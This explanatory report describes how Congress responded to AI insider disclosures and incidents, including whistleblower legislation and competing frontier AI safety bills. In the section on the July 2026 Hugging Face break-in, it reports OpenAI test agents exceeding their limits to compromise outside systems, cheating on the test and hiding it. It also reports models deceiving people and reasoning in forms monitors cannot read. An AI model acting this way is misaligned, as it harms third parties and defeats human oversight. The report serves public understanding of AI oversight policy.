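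His subcommittee heard from three parents on September 16. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had each lost a teenage son to suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A third parent, who testified anonymously, described a son's self-harm. Their children had used ChatGPT or Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, not Meta's products. The testimony therefore provided little evidence about whether Meta's rules had hurt anyone, but it gave senators a reason to write bills covering the whole industry.

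On October 28, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also make chatbots disclose that they are not human and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors. The privacy objection to age checks, also raised in the debate over the Kids Online Safety Act, applies more directly to the GUARD Act because it would require them outright.

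Members of Congress introduced the GUARD Act less than eleven weeks after the leak, and the Kids Online Safety Act five months after the first report on Facebook's research. But a single member can introduce a bill, and the GUARD Act was still not law by early December 2026.

Companies acted sooner. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. The company was also facing lawsuits from families, so the bill was at most one reason for the ban.

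### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Existing federal law protects AI insiders only in certain cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may cover employees of publicly traded companies who report securities violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The act was of little use to an employee of OpenAI, a private company, who was worried about a dangerous model. Congress has often filled such gaps one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear energy in 1978 and the airlines as examples.

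The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

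Insiders' beliefs would have to be reasonable, but not necessarily correct. Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems would fit the first category, even if the weak controls broke no law.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In their cases, courts consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A general fear that AI will one day escape human control would probably fail this test. A report that a particular model had broken out of its test environment, and that the company planned to run the same test again, would have a much better chance of passing. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the coverage of dangers that break no law to be the bill's most important feature.

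Protection would also depend on whom the insider told. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, the insider's supervisors, and others at the company with the power to deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or the public. Testimony to a Senate subcommittee would qualify if it concerned one of the three categories, but the bill would not protect an employee who gave a document like Meta's chatbot rules only to Reuters.

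Employers could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against a current or former worker for making a protected report. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include the worker's old job, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

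Workers who don't complain to the Labor Department within 90 days might never get to court, even though the bill would give them at least three years to sue, and up to ten in some cases. They would have to complain to the department before suing, and the bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from an airline whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline.

### Where critics find gaps

The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, while an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. They propose protecting reports of the danger itself.

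The requirement may be less of a burden than they fear, because the reasonable-belief standard applies to the company's response as well as to the danger. A whistleblower would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Letting a company fix a problem before an employee takes it to the government also has some merit. But under this wording, an employee who discovered a serious danger the day before a model's release might have to choose between waiting for management to respond and reporting at once without clear protection. Removing the phrase would solve that, but it would also protect reports about dangers that the company was already handling well.

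Confidentiality agreements are a source of deeper disagreement. The bill would stop a company from using one to punish a protected report, but not from asking employees to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues want a ban on imposing sweeping agreements, like the SEC's. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, that such agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Grassley has said his bill "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements", which companies also use to protect ordinary trade secrets. The two aims are compatible if the ban covers only terms that restrict reports to the government. It would be simpler to require every agreement to state plainly that employees remain free to report to the government.

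The bill's treatment of equity is also uncertain. Back pay clearly includes lost wages, but a court might consider shares in a private company too speculative to count. Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organizes, so the company can pressure them without firing anyone. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would explicitly make taking back equity a form of retaliation.

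Even that sentence would not have fully settled Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI, which threatened his equity because he would not promise silence, not because he had reported a danger to the government. The bill would have protected his right to speak to Congress whatever he signed, but OpenAI could still have demanded that he promise not to criticize it in public.

The bill also leaves a gap for people who test AI systems without being on the developer's payroll, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Gitau and colleagues explain that researchers at an outside evaluation organization usually have a contract with that organization, not with the company whose model they test. If these researchers reported that the company had misrepresented their results, the company could cut off their access without breaking the proposed law. Gitau and colleagues suggest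 covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would protect invited testers but not independent researchers who probe public products, often at the risk of losing their accounts.

Gitau and colleagues also want to cover violations of state AI laws, since states have passed more AI laws than Congress has. Some of those violations would already qualify as substantial dangers, but a company might break a state law without creating such a danger, for example by missing a filing deadline or publishing an incomplete safety plan. Their other proposals include protecting people who go public when official channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent, which is close to what the Right to Warn letter requested.

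They would also add fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is up to $50 million, a stronger deterrent than double back pay for one engineer. They would presume retaliation if a company punished an employee within 90 days of a report, because motives are hard to prove, as in the dispute over OpenAI's firing of a safety executive in January 2026. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason.

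### From referral to the defense bill

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans, Blackburn and Hawley, and three Democrats, Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz. Five of the six sat on the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chaired, and he could have scheduled a markup himself if the bill had gone there. But it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, because its main subject is employment and it relies on the Labor Department.

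MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House. The proposal therefore had support from both parties in both chambers.

Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project, wrote to Cassidy later in 2025 in support of the Senate bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted their argument that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The letter did not lead to a markup of the bill.

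In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, still listed the May 15, 2025 referral as the bill's last action. Only one of the HELP Committee's 23 members was a cosponsor. The bill had stalled by then. Cassidy may have opposed it, or other bills may have mattered more to him.

The amendment that Grassley and Coons filed to the defense authorization bill that month could bypass the committee, but filing an amendment does not bring it to a vote. A filed amendment is "ordered to lie on the table", so senators can call it up later if their leaders agree to make time. One page of the Congressional Record (2026) for June 23 lists 47 such amendments to the defense bill. The Senate numbers amendments to all bills in one sequence, and those numbers rose by more than 500 over the next three weeks. Most amendments have no chance of a separate vote, so sponsors usually need to get theirs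 into a package negotiated by the senators who manage the bill.

Other AI measures did get into the defense bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had gotten the AI OVERWATCH Act, a proposal on exports of advanced chips, into the Senate's version. Unlike Grassley and Coons, Banks sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the bill. Chip exports are also more obviously connected to defense than employment rights are, although the whistleblower proposal explicitly covers dangers to national security and the theft of advanced AI.

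In August, while the whistleblower amendment awaited a vote, Sayidali and colleagues credited it with extending protection to contractors, but the bill introduced in 2025 already covered them. The amendment's advantage over that bill was that it was attached to the must-pass defense bill. The House had passed its own version, according to AFGE, a federal employees' union, so negotiators would have to agree on a common text.

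Obernolte's draft is another route to whistleblower protection, which it would combine with audits and transparency rules. It also has a part headed "Federalization", and a dispute over preemption could delay the whole draft. The defense bill avoids that dispute if negotiators accept the whistleblower text on its own. As of early December 2026, the protections were not law, and the whistleblower bill had not moved beyond introduction.

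## What did Congress do after the 2026 warnings about OpenAI?

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress wrote to the company, opened a Senate investigation and held a public hearing. They also introduced bills on frontier AI, partly in response to warnings from AI companies' own staff. As of early December, none of the bills had advanced, and it was unclear whether OpenAI had answered lawmakers' most pointed questions.

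### The break-in and the warnings before it

The break-in grew out of a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. Liu reported that Chris Painter gave senators these figures in September. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident. He said the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

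The *New York Times* reported on September 29 that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring. The employees seem to have identified a real weakness. According to Constantin, OpenAI said at the end of October that its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. A replay is easier than live monitoring because the engineers already know what happened. Even so, a day's notice might have been enough to stop the test.

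The two employees took their concern to executives, not to Congress. The public first learned of it from the *Times* report, which came after lawmakers had begun questioning OpenAI about the break-in.

### Letters and a Senate investigation

OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar's first letter left out the company's logs. It also left out the employees' warnings, as Casar and 19 other House Democrats later pointed out. Leaving out the warnings is most serious if Casar had asked what executives knew beforehand. If he had asked only about the incident, OpenAI's answer could have been accurate but of little use.

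Hawley was better placed to press OpenAI because he belonged to the majority party and chaired a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on September 10 that he was investigating the break-in. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

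Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and that its leaders approved restarting the tests in early July "without understanding what the agents were doing" (quoted in International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026). If Hawley and the *Times* are both right, executives had two warnings, one from their staff and one from the agents' behavior.

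Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate questions that week, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It is unclear whether the company answered Hawley's questions by his deadline.

### What senators heard in September

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited senators of both parties to an hour-long private briefing on September 16. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Nobody from an AI company was on the list. Senators can ask basic questions more freely in private, but the public cannot judge what they learned, and without OpenAI in the room, nobody could confirm or dispute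 what the speakers said about the company.

Hawley's subcommittee held its public hearing on September 30, the day after the *Times* report. Altman had declined to come, so all the witnesses were outsiders. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI but now ran the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. None of the witnesses had firsthand knowledge of what OpenAI's executives knew before the break-in.

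Kokotajlo did tell senators how little outsiders had been able to investigate. In his spoken testimony, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said there had been several rogue groups of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of these incidents and gave it six days on site. Painter's figures therefore describe only part of what happened. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, worried that the public might never hear about many such incidents.

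Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI models, testified that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. A year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form people could not fully understand. Such reasoning makes oversight harder because evaluators often look for deception by reading a model's written reasoning. Hobbhahn recommended keeping that reasoning readable and having independent experts test models throughout their development, but said researchers had no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning they could not read.

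The witnesses and senators proposed different remedies. Hawley favored liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Kokotajlo wanted much more transparency and a slower race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent.

Congress could adopt both ideas. Liability makes a company pay after something has gone wrong, which is little help if the damage is catastrophic. A limit on computing power would apply before any damage, so it would impose large costs even if Kokotajlo's fears turned out to be mistaken.

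### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

By October 1, news had broken that OpenAI had fired safety researchers, as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it.

OpenAI said it fired the employees for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking up about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety organization. CBS News reported that OpenAI presented the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust.

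Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that they had not leaked a story about new model designs to the news site The Information. Korbak said his contacts with METR were part of his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, said that senior leaders supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing any materials.

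An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and Wang said the IT department had failed to remove the access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

The two sides agree that there was close contact with outside safety groups but disagree about whether it broke the rules. Settling this would require the messages and the rules that applied when the researchers sent them. Both may be hard to get. Disappearing messages leave little to inspect, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Unfinished policies make an honest misunderstanding plausible, but they also make it hard for the researchers to prove they had permission.

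The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped them, because it would not cover conversations with an outside research group. Congress would have to decide whether to protect those conversations, which is difficult because they can expose trade secrets as well as dangers.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but it has not. In mid-November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organizations to assess its work from inside. The firings may still have made other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders, which the agreements cannot fully undo.

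### Casar's October letter and new reports of staff fears

On October 29, Casar and the 19 other Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted it to promise to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. The pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could end it without asking Congress.

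The letter set a deadline of November 13. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by then. Casar, as a member of the minority, could not compel a response.

On November 24, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Some researchers thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

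The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few disgruntled employees were worried. But the two OpenAI employees' warning about a specific failure to monitor tests gave a committee more to investigate than anonymous accounts of a general fear do.

Three Democratic senators and Sanders responded with public statements. Mark Kelly of Arizona called for independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year.

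### From stalled talks to competing bills

A broad Senate bill had seemed close in September. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. One idea was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters (2026) reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*.

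Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, told Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text.

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which had been pending for almost a year. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and Trahan later revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two bills that appeared in the first week of December, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

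| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would do the testing or checking | Who could block a model | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department program | Developers could not release a model without joining the program | Introduced September 2025; stalled |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed private organizations | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Introduced; in House committees |
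| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Licensed private organizations | Federal government | Revised text released |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Licensed private organizations | Federal regulator, by refusing approval | Introduced December 3 |

According to FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, the July version of FRONTIER would have private organizations judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor check that the company followed it. The bill would also require developers to report serious safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

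SAFE would have government staff test models before a company used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet federal safety standards. Companies would pay fewer of the people who evaluate them, which would reduce one conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit enough experts to test the models.

The bills also differ in what happens when the evidence is uncertain. Under MONITOR, a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it, so a lack of evidence would delay the release. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a release could go ahead unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing is safer if dangerous models are hard to recognize, but it would also delay many harmless ones.

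Neither approach would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It happened during a test, so a rule about public releases would have applied too late. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version of FRONTIER does cover models that a company uses only internally. SAFE's evaluators would work inside the company, so they might have noticed that nobody was properly watching the tests. They would have been more likely to notice if employees felt free to tell them.

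SAFE also comes closest to what Kokotajlo recommended. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require limits on how quickly models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Like Hawley, the sponsors also want liability for developers, who would be responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

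Most of SAFE's requirements would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the companies' duties would begin in July 2028. Kokotajlo had told senators he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. If they did, the government could be setting up its evaluation program just as the systems it was meant to evaluate became much harder to control.

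The White House has set a shorter deadline. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

### How much did the insiders change?

The break-in, which OpenAI had made public, prompted most of what Congress did before October. Casar's August letter and Hawley's investigation were both about it. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Hawley also used recent warnings about AI's threat to humanity to strengthen his case. But he began investigating before the *Times* reported what the two OpenAI employees had told executives.

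FRONTIER's main ideas predate the break-in. Its sponsors developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The June draft of that larger bill already required outside audits for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Lieu's bill, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, dates from July 23, the same day as FRONTIER.

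In early September, several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), their warnings revived interest in these bills. But when Hawley and Blumenthal requested a vote, they emphasized the incidents, writing that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat.

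The influences on the newer bills are harder to separate. When the sponsors of SAFE released an outline on November 19, Don Beyer cited both recent incidents and experts' warnings, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Adam Schiff, the California Democrat behind MONITOR, had also mentioned both in September. But in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he added that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. Axios's report on staff fears came out five days after SAFE's outline, so it cannot explain the outline.

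The insiders' influence is clearest in the October 29 letter. Lawmakers could check OpenAI's August reply against the employees' warnings, and the firings gave them new questions to ask. Neither the warnings nor the firings led directly to a law protecting employees. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" when it asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards. But it left whistleblower protection out of its minimum demands and listed it among other measures that deserved attention.

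The elections delayed action at first. Johnson signaled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. He also objected that heavy regulation could "smother American innovation". Trump called the warnings about AI destroying humanity a hoax. The recess explains why nothing passed in October, but Republican leaders also had little interest in acting sooner.

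The prospect of Democratic gains also affected what members proposed. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October, Democrats were preparing alternatives in case Republicans tried to pass their own bill between the election and the new Congress. Beyer and Jacobs already disliked the July version of FRONTIER because it would override some state laws. By December, SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER all left stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision, so SAFE, which had one Republican sponsor, was the only bipartisan bill of the three.

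Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Schiff's bill has at most a month left before the current Congress ends. He and the other Democratic sponsors are in effect stating what they want from the next one, when they will be able to schedule hearings and markups themselves. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and the signature of a president who has dismissed the danger.

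## Why does attention rarely turn into a vote?

A single member of Congress can respond to a disclosure with a letter, and a committee chair can hold a hearing. But a vote on a bill depends on committee chairs, the majority party's leaders and, in the Senate, usually members of both parties. A shocking disclosure may interest all of them at once, but they seldom agree on a bill's text before they move on to other issues.

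### What theories of attention predict

In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem long before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people confident that it can be solved quickly. Enthusiasm cools as they learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and another issue takes its place. Downs expected this cycle for problems that directly hurt only a minority and come from arrangements that benefit many others. Instagram fits this description fairly well. Under his theory, a disclosure would lead to a burst of hearings and bills, then a long decline in interest.

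Interest in Facebook's research did not fade when Downs's theory would predict. The Kids Online Safety Act kept gaining supporters for years after Haugen testified. Downs did allow that an issue keeps some extra attention after its peak, but fading interest cannot be the main reason that a bill with 75 Senate cosponsors has waited for a vote.

The political scientist John Kingdon put more weight on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that three "streams" run mostly independently: problems that need attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when all three come together in a brief "window". A disclosure mainly affects the first stream. Under Kingdon's theory, it will therefore lead to a law only if someone already has a workable bill and the people in power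 are willing to pass it.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Sources quoted in LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, said his resignation was a large part of the motive for Senate talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. Senators were paying attention to the problem, but the talks stalled without an agreed text, weeks before an election and under a president who opposed regulation.

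In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject tends to stay nearly the same for years while a small group of specialists and interested parties controls it, and then changes abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. The abrupt changes come when people start to see the subject differently, or when advocates take it to a new venue, such as a court or a state legislature. Under this theory, most disclosures would be followed by no new law, and a few by a very large one. Solender's examples of laws that followed crises include the first major federal gun safety law in decades, which Congress passed in 2022.

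If Baumgartner and Jones are right, five years without a law is weak evidence that disclosures have had no effect, because pressure can build before a sudden change. But their theory is little help in predicting when the change will come. It is consistent with Congress acting on AI next year or waiting another decade.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that legislators often wait for someone else to find a problem because this takes less time and lets them claim credit for helping. They compared routine inspection of government agencies to a police patrol. Under the alternative, which they called a "fire alarm", citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and Congress responds when they complain.

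An insider's disclosure works much like an alarm, and the theory correctly predicts quick letters and hearings. But McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about agencies, which Congress can correct because it writes their laws and sets their budgets. Congress has no such control over OpenAI, and no federal statute makes an agency responsible for the safety of the company's models. Without a new law, members can do little in response to a disclosure except ask questions.

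### Where do most bills die?

In the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, members introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 of them, about 1.7 percent, became law. The table below breaks the path from introduction to law into steps. The first and last counts are real totals, with the first rounded. The two middle counts are illustrative, based on the assumptions that committees report one bill in ten, a common rule of thumb, and that half of those pass one chamber.

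| Step | Bills remaining | Chance of surviving the step | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,000 | – | – |
| Reported by committee | 1,600 (assumed) | 10% | 92% |
| Passed by one chamber | 800 (assumed) | 50% | 5% |
| Enacted | 274 | 34% | 3% |

Multiplying the three chances (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.34) gives the overall 1.7 percent. The main result does not depend much on the assumptions. If committees reported 15 percent of bills instead of 10, about 86 percent of the bills that failed would still fail before a committee vote.

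A serious bill has better odds than these, because members introduce many bills to take a position, without expecting them to pass. Leaders can also bring a bill to the floor without a committee report, and a bill that appears to have died may have become law as part of another one. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson called such bills "legislative hitchhikers" in a 2020 study, *More Effective Than We Thought*. Grassley and Coons want their whistleblower amendment to become law this way.

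Narrow AI bills have often survived committee. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties told their leaders that committees had already reported "dozens of bipartisan bills", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The narrow bills were mostly waiting for floor time, though a few had gone further. A bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). But no broad federal framework for AI had gotten out of committee in either chamber by August, Boudreaux reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*.

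### Who can stop a bill?

Referring a bill to several committees can give each chair a chance to delay it. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, covered subjects that belong to at least four House committees. Its 269 pages dealt with AI developers, school curricula, labor statistics, financial crimes and sharing information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Speaker can set deadlines for committees that share a bill, but has no reason to do so unless he or she wants the bill to move.

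The chair of the main committee matters most to whether a bill gets a vote. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Obernolte and Trahan had spent months negotiating, but neither could schedule a markup.

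Chairs also hold back bills they like. Cruz was helping to write the Senate's AI bill and said he wanted to move it. But he would not hold a markup without a bipartisan agreement, and in late September he told Everett and Gold that a markup "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. A committee majority could have approved a Republican bill without Democratic votes, but the bill would then have had little chance on the Senate floor, so Cruz had a practical reason to wait.

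The majority's leaders decide which reported bills get floor time, even when a crowded agenda limits their options. In September 2026 John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see an AI solution that was "going to have a vote" and cited a tight schedule and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune was working on the Klobuchar bill himself but was unsure that it would get any traction "with everything going on right now". Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

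A contested bill can occupy the Senate for more than a week because ending debate takes time as well as 60 votes. Republicans began this Congress with 53 seats, so they needed at least seven other senators to end debate on such a bill. After supporters file a motion to end debate, they must wait until the second day of session for the vote, and opponents can then use up to 30 more hours. Supporters may have to do this twice, once to begin considering the bill and again to finish it.

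Unanimous consent avoids all of this and is fast enough for a crisis, but one senator can block it, so it favors bills that face little opposition. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate on September 29 to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also planned to seek unanimous consent, for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely to pass afterward, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

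Every unfinished bill will lapse on January 3, 2027. The Klobuchar proposal builds on a bill that she and Thune got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call. That bill lapsed when the term ended, so two years later its sponsors were again looking for a markup. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, had 164 days to get through every step, and the House was away for six weeks of that time for the elections.

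Democrats will control the schedule next year, but Trump can still veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this an opportunity for a modest compromise. Democrats could equally pass ambitious bills that they know Trump will veto, then campaign on them in 2028.

### How preemption holds up narrower bills

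The dispute over state AI laws has made it harder for Congress to pass AI bills. Many Republicans and AI companies want one national standard that overrides state laws, known as preemption, because complying with 50 sets of rules is expensive. Most Democrats and safety groups, and some Republicans, want to keep state laws at least until Congress passes something as strong. Supporters of preemption need to include it in a bill that can pass, and people who want federal safety rules may have to accept preemption to get Republican votes.

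Supporters of preemption first tried the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate under special rules. The House version included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. Blackburn negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it still endangered laws that protect children. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they would lose. Still, the vote showed that few senators would defend displacing state laws when the bill offered no federal safety rules in return.

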